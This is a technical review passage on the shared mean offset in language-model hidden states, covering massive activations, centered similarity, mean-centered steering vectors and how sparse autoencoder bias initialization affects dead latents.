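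Setting the unusually large entries to zero made the perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero had no effect. Replacing the large entries with their averages changed neither measure noticeably. The model therefore depends on these entries being large but not on their small variations, so Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as fixed biases.

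Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found that replacing massive activations with their averages was almost always safe, but setting them to zero was catastrophic in some models and nearly harmless in others. They found no clear way to predict which models would fail. They also found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, so a model can be capable without them.

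*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single entries to the whole hidden state of a token with massive activations. After RMSNorm, these hidden states are nearly identical across texts. In Llama-2-7B, the variance of their entries is about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. Replacing the entire normalized state with a precomputed average preserved the model's performance.

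Much of this constancy follows from normalization. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest entries alone give the token a norm of almost 3,000, while the median entry is only about 0.2, so dividing by the norm makes all the other entries tiny. How attention uses the vector is better evidence that it has a function. Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to retrieve. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary tokens' queries point toward the key of the constant vector, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The head's value matrix then maps that vector to nearly zero, so the head can place its attention there while adding almost nothing to the other tokens' residual streams.

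Comparing the effect of setting massive activations to zero with the effect of setting them to their average shows whether the model relies on their constant value or on their variation. Comparing the interventions on μ makes the same distinction. But these experiments don't show that μ has the same function as massive activations, which occur on a few tokens, many of which a good estimate of μ excludes.

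### Whether less anisotropy makes a better model

Reducing anisotropy has had mixed results, which suggests that it is not simply a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) as finding that regularization, an added training penalty, can work best when it preserves or increases anisotropy. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, report that Ding and colleagues (2022) tried to restore isotropy in trained models and often found no statistically significant gain.

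The effect may depend on the task. Mickus and Attieh note that isotropy has helped with word similarity, document retrieval and transfer between languages, all of which require fine-grained comparisons. They also argue that isotropy hurts classification because it conflicts with clusters. That argument concerns only the spread of the vectors, so it doesn't justify keeping μ. Subtracting μ leaves every cluster intact, and a linear classifier can compensate by adjusting its bias.

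Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models with up to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and amount of data. They measured the effective rank of the output embedding matrix, which is low when a few singular values are much larger than the rest. Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Some models of the same size with nearly the same loss differed twofold in effective rank. Larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving the model.

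They also tested an earlier claim that low rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. Pythia-14M deteriorated just as its effective rank fell sharply, while a closely matched OLMo model kept both its rank and its performance. Another OLMo model, trained on less data with smaller batches, had a much lower rank but still didn't deteriorate, so low rank can't be enough on its own to cause deterioration. It did have a practical drawback, as the models with the most extreme collapse degraded most when converted to lower precision.

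Kulkarni and colleagues found that average cosine similarity added little information beyond effective rank. One reason not to expect it to predict performance for output embeddings is that adding the same vector to all of them can bring the average cosine as close to 1 as we like without changing any prediction. This argument doesn't apply to hidden states in the middle of the network, but in this study the geometry of the final-layer states didn't explain differences in performance either.

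### The artifact view and the functional view

The strongest argument that μ is an artifact is that models might do as well or better without it. An untrained network can already have a long μ, Adam shifts the output embeddings for reasons unrelated to meaning, and removing the mean of those embeddings makes training more stable without making predictions worse. On this view, removing μ from a trained model does damage only because the later weights have adapted to it.

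A shared offset can also make learning harder. Suppose a linear layer learns to minimize squared error from inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The curvature of the loss with respect to its weights is then determined by

Σ + μμᵀ.

The curvature in the direction of μ is at least ‖μ‖², and high curvature limits the safe learning rate. Subtracting μ from the inputs removes the ‖μ‖² term.

Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, make a similar argument about the outputs of activation functions, which are mostly positive. For each token, they subtracted the average over all the neurons in a layer, rather than an average over tokens. This reduced the loss of GPT-2 small by only about 0.01 after 300,000 training steps. The average over neurons can also carry information. In an image model they trained, this average alone was enough to reconstruct a recognizable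 picture early in training, although the model relied on it less later.

The strongest argument that the shared vector μ has a function is that a network needs constants, and many modern models have no bias parameters to supply them. In such a model, Wμ can act as the bias, and training can adjust it easily. If the average gradient at the layer's output over N tokens is δ, a gradient step with learning rate η changes an ordinary bias by −ηNδ. The part of the weight update that comes from the two averages, δ and μ, is −ηNδμᵀ, which changes Wμ by −ηN‖μ‖²δ. If ‖μ‖ is 30, Wμ changes 900 times as much as an ordinary bias would, though Adam's rescaling changes this factor.

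Tuomi's results for Phi-2 also favor the functional view, because later blocks rebuilt the component along μ after an intervention removed it. If μ were only a leftover from early layers, that component would have stayed low. This doesn't prove that the model needs μ, since blocks that write a constant vector would keep writing it even if nothing used it.

These views are compatible if the model needs a constant but doesn't need it to be a long vector in the residual stream. Testing this requires training two models, one ordinary and one with explicit biases in every block and a penalty on γ. If the second model predicts as well as the first, the function is real, but biases can perform it instead of μ. If it predicts worse even with a tuned penalty, the shared vector does something that biases can't, such as preserving magnitude through normalization.

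Sun, Chen and colleagues ran a version of this experiment for massive activations. They gave GPT-2 explicit biases in its attention keys and values, and the massive activations disappeared. Owen and colleagues found that the same change didn't remove them in every architecture, so a result for μ in one small model would need to be repeated in others.

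## Subtracting the mean when comparing and steering

Similarity scores and steering vectors both need correcting for μ. We can do this on saved hidden states without removing μ from the running model. It is harder to decide which mean to subtract and whether to remove anything else with it.

### Centered cosine similarity

Centered cosine similarity is the ordinary cosine similarity of x − μ and y − μ. To compare two tokens at one layer:

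1. Estimate μ at that layer from text of the same kind that doesn't include the items being compared, leaving out padding and first tokens.
2. Subtract μ from both hidden states.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the results.

One can compare whole texts by averaging the hidden states within each text and then subtracting μ. As an example, suppose μ = (8, 6, 0) and there are three hidden states, x = (9, 6, 2), y = (10, 6, −1) and z = (10, 6, 4).

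| Pair | Cosine | After subtracting μ | Centered cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.96 | (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −1) | 0 |
| x and z | 0.99 | (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 4) | 1 |

Before centering, both pairs look nearly identical. After centering, x and y are at right angles, and x and z point in exactly the same direction.

Subtracting μ has to come before scaling hidden states to length 1. If μ has norm 30, subtracting it from a state that already has length 1 leaves little except −μ. Scaling first also works if the mean subtracted is that of the scaled states. The Pearson correlation between the entries of two vectors subtracts each vector's own average entry instead of μ, as LayerNorm does, so it leaves μ almost intact.

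### Removing leading components too

Mu and Viswanath's method for word vectors, all-but-the-top, subtracts μ and also removes each vector's projection onto the first D principal components of the centered vectors. Those components largely track word frequency, so without this step two rare words can look similar just because both are rare. As a rule of thumb, D is about a hundredth of the number of dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, they used D = 3 for Word2Vec and D = 2 for GloVe. Their printed algorithm projects the original vector rather than the centered one, which leaves a small constant along each removed direction if μ has a component there. Projecting the centered vector avoids this.

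They tested both sets of vectors on seven word-similarity datasets, and the correlation with human ratings rose by an average of 1.7 points (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The largest gain was for GloVe on rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0. Only one of the 14 scores fell, from 77.0 to 74.4 for GloVe on a dataset of just 65 word pairs. Scores on word analogies rose by only 0.4 points. Solving an analogy already involves subtracting one word vector from another, which cancels part of what the vectors share.

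These scores don't separate the effect of subtracting μ from the effect of removing components. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, tested the two steps separately on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. They averaged the hidden states in each sentence, computed cosine similarities between sentences and correlated these with human ratings. They also tried centering within clusters, by sorting the hidden states into 27 groups and subtracting each group's mean. The tests that removed components removed 12.

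| Model | Unchanged | μ subtracted | μ and components removed | Clusters centered | Clusters centered, components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.1 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 67.7 | 74.0 |
| RoBERTa | 34.0 | 37.7 | 66.0 | 60.3 | 73.9 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 61.0 |

In the original models, every step improved the results. Subtracting μ alone gave about a third of the gain from full all-but-the-top in BERT and about a ninth in RoBERTa, so most of the distortion came from the leading components. In the versions fine-tuned on sentence similarity, subtracting μ did no harm, but every other step made the results worse.

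Centering each cluster separately can help one model and hurt another. Suppose one cluster is centered on (5, 0) and another on (−5, 0), with an overall mean of zero. The points (5, 1) and (−5, 1) have a cosine similarity of −0.92. After we center each cluster, both points become (0, 1) and their similarity is 1. This helps if the clusters separate frequent words from rare ones, as some do in the original models, but it hurts if they separate topics and we want to know whether two sentences share a topic.

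Fine-tuning seems to move the useful information into the leading components. Fine-tuned BERT scored 82.9 without the 700 weakest of its 768 directions, slightly better than without the 12 strongest. Subtracting μ is therefore a reasonable default for comparisons, but removing components, centering clusters and standardizing each coordinate need to be checked against held-out labels. Standardizing can help when outlier dimensions still dominate the centered scores.

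### Reading vectors through the vocabulary

Researchers often interpret a vector v by listing the vocabulary items whose output embeddings match it best. Both v and the embeddings can contain a shared offset. As in the output layer, the embeddings' offset doesn't affect a ranking by the dot product eᵢ·v, but an offset μ in v does.

The embeddings' offset matters when a ranking uses lengths or cosines. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) looked for the vocabulary items most closely associated with each attention head in GPT-2 small. They projected every output embedding (also called an unembedding vector) onto the subspace spanned by one of the head's weight matrices, then ranked the items by projection length.

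Long embeddings tend to have long projections. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two lengths averaged 0.73. The model's long embeddings often belong to rare tokens, including "glitch tokens" that barely appeared in its training data. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 before projecting them removed the effect of length, but it also altered the dot product of each embedding with the bias β of the final LayerNorm, which is a fixed part of the token's logit. After scaling alone, this dot product was nearly uncorrelated with its original value. Subtracting the mean embedding ē before scaling preserved a strong correlation.

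We can see why by splitting the scaled dot product into two terms:

β·e/‖e‖ = β·ē/‖e‖ + β·(e − ē)/‖e‖.

The average cosine similarity between an embedding and ē is 0.518, so the first term is substantial. The term is also negative, because ē points partly away from β. Dividing by ‖e‖ brings it closer to zero for long embeddings, which raises the scores of rare tokens, while the second term lowers them. Subtracting ē removes the first term, and the average cosine with ē falls to −0.005. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare this subtraction to all-but-the-top. Their evidence consists of correlations in one small model, so they don't directly measure whether the resulting word lists are easier to interpret.

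### Why an average contains the offset

Jorgensen and colleagues introduced mean-centering for steering in 2023. They model each hidden state in a set of target texts as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ,

where f is the direction of the wanted behavior, αᵢ is its strength at that token, b is the offset shared by all text and vᵢ is everything else. If the vᵢ average to zero, the average over the target texts approaches ᾱf + b, where ᾱ is the average strength. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves ᾱf. If general text also contains a little of f, the difference gets shorter but keeps its direction.

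Suppose b has norm 30 and ᾱf has norm 3, at right angles to it. The raw averages for two unrelated behaviors then have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If we scale one of them to length 10 and add it to a hidden state, we add 9.95 along the offset b and only 1 along f. The extra offset lengthens every hidden state in the same direction, which shrinks the differences between tokens after normalization.

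The assumption that the vᵢ average to zero is the weak point, because anything the target texts all share survives the averaging. The fantasy, science fiction and sports stories came from GPT-3.5, prompted for stories of at most ten lines, while b came from a sample of web pages. Each centered vector therefore also encodes the difference between short generated stories and web pages. The word lists show traces of this difference. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, "Anyway" and "Basically" were among the 15 lowest-scoring items for both fantasy and sports.

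### What the original tests found

The identical word lists for the three genres came from layer 29 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. At layer 1, the raw lists differed but were also uninformative. The fantasy and science fiction lists shared words such as "ruined" and "crumbling", and the sports list was mostly unprintable characters. After centering, the layer-1 lists included "Elven" and "warrior" for fantasy and "interstellar" and "asteroid" for science fiction.

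For the toxicity test, Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the first halves of toxic comments and steered its continuations. According to two classifiers, a centered vector made from loving text produced the least toxic and most positive continuations, beating both the uncentered version and a vector made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". A centered vector made from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, so the choice of target text gave some control over the side effects.

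In the genre test, GPT-2 small continued stories from one genre while a vector steered it toward another. Words from the new genre became more common and words from the old one rarer. However, the test compared this output with unsteered text, so it shows that centered vectors work but not that they work because of centering.

The clearest comparison used function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. The simplest way to make one is to average hidden states over prompts that do contain examples. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adding such a vector at layer 15 gave an average accuracy of 29.2% on six tasks without centering and 45.7% with it. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while the other four tasks improved slightly.

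Centering helped at most but not all layers of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy is strongest, but differences in average cosine similarity between layers didn't seem to predict the gains. This may be because the average cosine compares μ with the overall spread of hidden states, whereas the damage to a steering vector depends on how long μ is compared with ᾱf. A layer can therefore have a modest average cosine but a very weak task direction.

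### Choosing what to subtract

General text is only one possible baseline. Suppose we want a vector for positive sentiment and have a set of positive film reviews. Let p be the direction from negative to positive sentiment, q the direction for expressing any opinion, and t the direction for films. The hidden states of the positive reviews average μ + 3p + 2q + 4t, and those of negative film reviews average μ − 3p + 2q + 4t.

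| Baseline | What remains after subtraction |
|---|---|
| None | μ + 3p + 2q + 4t |
| General text | 3p + 2q + 4t |
| Neutral statements about films | 3p + 2q |
| Negative film reviews | 6p |

Subtracting a baseline dataset's average from another dataset's average cancels μ, because both averages contain it. This removes the need to estimate μ separately, and it also cancels anything else the datasets share. The method is usually called *difference in means*, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it as widely used. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that earlier contrastive methods may have implicitly centered their vectors in this way.

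Some concepts, such as a fantasy story, have no opposite to use as a baseline. Positive and negative sentiment are opposites, but they may not lie at two ends of a single line, in which case the difference between them mixes "more positive" with "less negative". *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared opposite and neutral baselines using conceptors, which are filters that keep the directions in which a set of hidden states varies most and shrink the others. Filters fitted to both positive and negative examples strengthened both kinds of sentiment more consistently than filters fitted to one kind and neutral text. This supports using an opposite when the goal is to strengthen either side, although a filter rescales what is already in the hidden state, while a steering vector adds the same vector to every hidden state.

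With many categories, a common baseline is the average over all of them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The researchers averaged each emotion's hidden states from the 50th token of each story onward, then subtracted the mean across emotions. Using the same topics for every emotion lets topic effects cancel in the subtraction, and starting at the 50th token also keeps first tokens out of the average.

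It makes no difference to the direction whether the baseline includes the target category. If there are C categories with equal weight, then

target mean − mean of all = (1 − 1/C) × (target mean − mean of the others).

Once we scale the vector to a chosen fraction of the local norm, the two versions are identical.

The baseline can also be a broad dataset chosen to cancel the model's ordinary behavior. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) used general instructions and responses as the baseline for a set of medical questions, so that the difference would contain medical content rather than the style of an assistant. They found that vectors made this way still mix several concepts, and trained an SAE on the differences to separate the concepts.

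Both averages should weight their examples the same way. Hiramatsu and colleagues average over all tokens, which gives long responses more influence. For speech recognition, *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) instead averages within each speaker before averaging across speakers, so that someone with many recordings doesn't dominate the group.

The token position also matters. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only which hidden states went into the vector. Across three models, steering succeeded 19.8% of the time with averages over answers that displayed the target behavior, an approach close to the original mean-centering recipe, and 47.6% of the time with hidden states at the last token of a prompt asking for the behavior. A baseline for such a last-token vector should come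 from the same position, because the mean at the end of a prompt can differ from the mean over all tokens. Ye and colleagues obtain this baseline by running only the final part of each prompt, without the instruction or examples that call for the behavior. Subtracting the resulting hidden state cancels the effects of the chat formatting and the question along with μ.

### Setting a direction to zero or to its average

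Some experiments remove a concept instead of adding it. The interventions described earlier for the mean direction also work for any other direction, such as a unit vector s for sentiment. Zero ablation sets the coordinate x·s to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average, μ·s. The results differ by the constant vector (μ·s)s, so the choice matters whenever μ has a component along s.

Suppose μ has norm 30 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with s. The average coordinate is then 6.

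| Review | Original coordinate | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Neutral | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Positive | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Both interventions make the reviews indistinguishable along s. But setting the coordinate to zero puts every review three times as far below neutral as the negative review was, so later layers may treat them all as extremely negative. Subtracting only the constant (μ·s)s shows how much of the effect comes from this shift, as it did with the mean direction. Massive activations are an extreme case of the same problem. Setting them to zero ruined some models, while setting them to their averages changed almost nothing.

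Conceptors also require choosing whether to subtract the mean. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues write the filtered state as c + C(h − c), where h is the hidden state, C is the filter and c is a reference point that can be zero or a mean. If the filter completely suppresses a direction, the filtered state has the same component along that direction as c.

The average also has to represent a neutral value. If 80% of the reviews are positive and the rest negative, the average coordinate in the example is 7.2, and mean ablation makes every review mildly positive. Using the midpoint between the two class averages, or the average over neutral text, avoids this.

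### Errors and how they show

Subtracting a mean computed on the wrong corpus leaves part of the offset in the hidden states. If the subtracted mean differs from the correct one by 30% of ‖σ‖, unrelated tokens still have an average centered cosine of about 0.08 instead of zero. In steering, the remaining offset makes vectors for unrelated concepts resemble one another, or fills their word lists with words about the topic of the training examples.

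*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures how much this can harm steering. The paper made vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the mean of all the class means, first with a natural mix of topics and then with about 90% of the examples drawn from one topic cluster. With the skewed examples, the vectors' cosine similarity with that topic's direction reached 0.849, and the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the topic direction restored the score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the loss. The paper's own method recovered most of the loss without topic labels, reaching 0.543, by keeping only directions in which the target class varies more than the others do. Matching topics across classes from the start is simpler where the data allow it.

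In the earlier example, first tokens of norm 1,000 added a vector of norm 7.8 to the mean of 128-token texts. Subtracting that mean gives every ordinary token an unwanted component of norm 7.8 in the opposite direction. With ‖σ‖ = 20, unrelated tokens then have an average centered cosine of about 0.13. Taking the difference between two datasets' means doesn't reliably cancel this component. If one dataset contains texts of 128 tokens and the other texts of 1,024 tokens, a component of norm 6.8 remains, more than twice the length of the behavior vector in the steering example. We can detect the problem by cutting the same texts into pieces of a different length and checking whether the vector changes.

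Removing too much is harder to notice, because the cleaned vectors can look better by every geometric measure. In the fine-tuned models above, all-but-the-top made the hidden states more isotropic but the similarity scores worse. Centering each class on its own mean can also remove too much, since the difference between the class means is often the content we want. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted 20 directions to positive reviews in Gemma-2-2B and tested them on held-out reviews. The directions captured 52% of the squared length of the difference between positive and negative reviews after centering on the positive reviews' own mean, but 78% after centering on a mean shared by both classes.

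Before removing components, we can check what share of the steering vector's squared length lies in them. It also helps to compute the components from text that doesn't vary in the concept of interest. Sofroniew and colleagues computed theirs from emotionally neutral transcripts and removed enough to account for half the variance in that text. Their main findings also held without this step.

Test data can also leak into the mean if we compute it from the test items. With only two items, subtracting their average turns them into exact opposites with a cosine similarity of −1, whatever they contain. With n items of equal centered length, the average similarity between different items is always −1/(n − 1), or about −0.11 for ten items. A larger test set makes this effect negligible, but its mean still contains whatever the items share. Mu and Viswanath raise this point about a method that removes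 the top direction of the test sentences, which for headlines may encode what news stories have in common. We can detect such a leak by checking whether an item's score changes when we add or drop other test items.

The remedy is to estimate both the mean and the steering vector on data kept separate from the test data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) builds the vector from half of its 100 items and tests it on the other half. A random split can still put near-duplicates or items on the same topic on both sides, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use a stricter split that holds out a whole review domain or discussion topic at a time.

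## Setting the bias of a sparse autoencoder

Every reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder has to include μ. Whether a constant bias vector or some of the latents supply it depends largely on the bias's initial value.

### Two forms of the same network

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which adds up the directions of the active latents. Let W be the encoder's weight matrix (one row per latent), c the encoder's own bias, D the decoder's matrix (one column per latent) and b the decoder bias. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses b only in the output:

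f = ReLU(Wx + c), x̂ = Df + b.

Here x is the hidden state, f is the list of latent activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Many other SAEs also subtract b from the input:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Df + b.

In this form b is also the pre-encoder bias, and researchers call it tied because the SAE subtracts the same vector before encoding and adds it back after decoding. Some SAEs replace the ReLU with a stricter rule. A top-k SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

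Multiplying out the tied encoder gives

W(x − b) + c = Wx + (c − Wb).

An untied SAE with the encoder bias c − Wb therefore computes the same activations. For example, a latent with the encoder row (1, 0), b = (10, 0) and c = −1 becomes active when the first coordinate of x exceeds 11. An encoder bias of −11 without the subtraction gives the same activations. The two forms can express the same functions.

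*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) similarly concludes that if an autoencoder can recover the sparse activations behind some data, it can still do so after a constant vector is added to every data point. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) skip centering in *VASAE* for a similar reason, arguing that learned biases can represent a constant offset. They are right that an SAE can represent the offset this way, but training may not find the biases that do so.

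The equivalence also requires an encoder bias. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a top-k SAE that computes W(x − b) with no encoder bias c. Removing the subtraction from that SAE would change which functions it can express.

A dead latent receives no gradient, so its row of W and its entry in c do not change. Training can still revive it if b is tied, because changing b shifts the input of every latent. An untied b affects only the output, so a latent whose input is always negative stays dead unless the training method includes something besides the ordinary loss to revive it.

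### What published SAEs do

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tied the bias and initialized it to the geometric median of the data, a center that extreme points barely affect. Simon and colleagues describe this starting point as the mean. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues began subtracting the bias from the input after SAEs without this step had failed on toy problems, but they didn't rigorously test its effect. Their SAE took as input feed-forward activations recorded after a ReLU. These are never negative, so their mean is nonzero even if the residual stream's mean is zero.

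*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also starts a tied bias at the geometric median, as does *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which works on embeddings of whole texts. Chatzoudis and colleagues, who study the image model CLIP, start it at the mean. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the decoder bias in both its standard SAE and its gated version, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The paper's training details don't give the bias's starting value.

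*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses this equivalence. Its SAEs train with a tied bias b that starts at zero. After training, the bias becomes part of the encoder's parameters, so the finished SAE takes x directly. Subtracting b before running one of these SAEs would center the input twice.

Anthropic stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the input. In its *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), both biases start at zero, and fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training. The recipe multiplies the data by a constant to give it an average norm of √d, which doesn't center it. *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) still starts the decoder bias at zero, but uses a sample of data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent is initially active on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens, where n is the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, that is 7.6%.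 Because the sampled inputs include the effect of μ, each encoder bias cancels that effect for its own latent. The decoder bias still contributes nothing at first, so the latents have to supply μ in the output.

| SAE | Subtracts b before encoding | Starting value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Yes | Geometric median |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Yes | Geometric median |
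| *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Yes | Geometric median |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | Yes | Mean |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Yes | Not given |
| *Gemma Scope* | During training only | Zero |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | No | Zero |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | No | Zero, with c set from data |

As a side effect, the subtraction can make the encoder rows of many latents nearly identical. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) examined a large group of such latents, which were almost never active and whose rows put most of their weight on neurons that were only weakly active throughout the data. After the subtraction, such a neuron gives the encoder a nearly constant nonzero input, which the encoder can use as an extra negative bias. When training pushes a latent's activation down, it therefore changes these weights along with c. Anthropic attributes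 the latents' rare activity to the sparsity penalty, so the subtraction explains only why their rows are alike.

### How a long μ decides a latent's fate

Simon and colleagues give the clearest account of when the starting value matters. Let w be one latent's row of the encoder. If both biases start at zero, the number that enters the ReLU is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The term w·μ is a constant shift that depends only on the latent. The term w·(x − μ) varies with the token.

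Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets a constant +10 from it and is active on every token, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active. Only a latent with almost no weight on that coordinate can respond to the rest of the hidden state.

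A latent can be dead at the start of training in two ways. Its input can be negative on every token, so the ReLU always outputs zero. In a top-k SAE, its input can also be positive but never among the k largest. In that case, the latents most closely aligned with μ are selected on every token, and the rest get no gradient.

### Calculating the share that starts dead

We can calculate from γ alone how many latents start dead. If w is a random unit vector in d dimensions, its dot product with any fixed vector of length L is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation L/√d. The shift w·μ therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents. The varying term typically has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.

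A latent survives if the varying term outweighs a negative shift on at least one token. Among N independent draws from a normal distribution, we expect one to exceed the mean by C standard deviations, where

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 100,000 tokens, C ≈ 4.26. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

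share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C‖σ‖/‖μ‖) = Φ(−C/γ).

The number of dimensions cancels out. The number of tokens matters little, since C rises only from 3.72 for 10,000 tokens to 4.75 for a million.

In the running example, ‖μ‖ = 30 and ‖σ‖ = 20. With 400 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1.5 for the shifts and 1 for the varying terms. A latent is dead only if its shift is below −4.26, which is 2.84 standard deviations below average. About 0.2% of latents have a shift that low.

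A top-k SAE sets a higher bar. When γ is large, the shifts largely determine the ranking, so a latent has to reach roughly the k-th largest shift among the n latents. The same steps then give

share that never enters the top k ≈ Φ(tₖ − C/γ), where tₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n).

This share includes the latents that are dead under ReLU. As γ grows, the share approaches 1 − k/n, because the same k latents are selected on every token. The table uses k = 64 and n = 8,192, for which tₖ ≈ 2.42.

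| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 34% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| Limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The top-k column is only a rough guide below γ = 3 because the varying terms can still reorder the latents there. Its values also depend on dictionary size. With 65,536 latents and the same k, the share at γ = 3 rises from 84% to about 95%.

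Both formulas assume that the varying terms are roughly normal. In layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, their largest value among 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations, instead of the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution, so some tokens activated latents that were predicted to be dead. Setting C = 8 in the ReLU formula at γ = 8 lowers the predicted share of dead latents from 30% to 16%. For data with such heavy tails, the standard formula gives an upper bound on this share.

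### How well γ predicts death

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data in which they could set γ directly. Deaths rose steadily with γ and followed the predicted curves. The result was the same whether they raised γ by lengthening μ or by reducing the spread around it, so deaths depend on the ratio of the two.

They then measured 454 combinations of model and layer, covering text, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by top-k. The predicted share can also be close for a single model. For AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, the top-k formula predicts 98.4%, and the measured share was about 98%.

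There is less evidence about language models. Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from text models, and the largest of these that generates text is Pythia-410M. These models also have a fairly small γ. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.64 in layer 11 of GPT-2, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.3. For that γ, the top-k formula gives 22% dead latents at the start, while Simon and colleagues found 33%. They found 10% in a layer of Pythia-410M and 4% in a layer of Pythia-70M.

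Training can repair damage on this scale. Centering changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia in the middle layers, where Simon and colleagues trained full SAEs. Zhang and colleagues skipped centering, which probably did little harm either. Their SAEs explain 96.5% of the variance in GPT-2 small and 93.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, where an average cosine of about 0.2 implies a γ of only 0.5.

We can't extend this reassurance to every language model. The average cosine of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B implies a γ of about 10. At that value, the formulas predict that 34% of latents are dead under ReLU and 98% never enter the top k. No one has tested these predictions on the two models, and γ may be lower at the layer of interest, but it would be risky to assume that Qwen3 behaves like GPT-2.

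### Why the bias learns μ slowly

If a tied bias can learn μ, training should eventually revive the latents that died because of μ. In the artificial data, this happened quickly when γ was small. At γ ≤ 5, the bias reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. At γ ≈ 20, it reached only about 90% after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion training examples. At γ ≥ 30, it reached only 50–70% after the same number of steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

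One reason is that encoder weights can respond to μ faster than the bias. A weight's gradient has the input as a factor, so it grows with ‖μ‖, while the bias's gradient doesn't. Even with an optimizer that changes every parameter by the same amount at each step, a small change in the weights has a large effect when the input is large. Simon and colleagues tried such an optimizer at γ = 20, and the latents captured μ within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. After a million steps, the bias had captured about 60% of a μ of length 10 but almost none of one of length 200.

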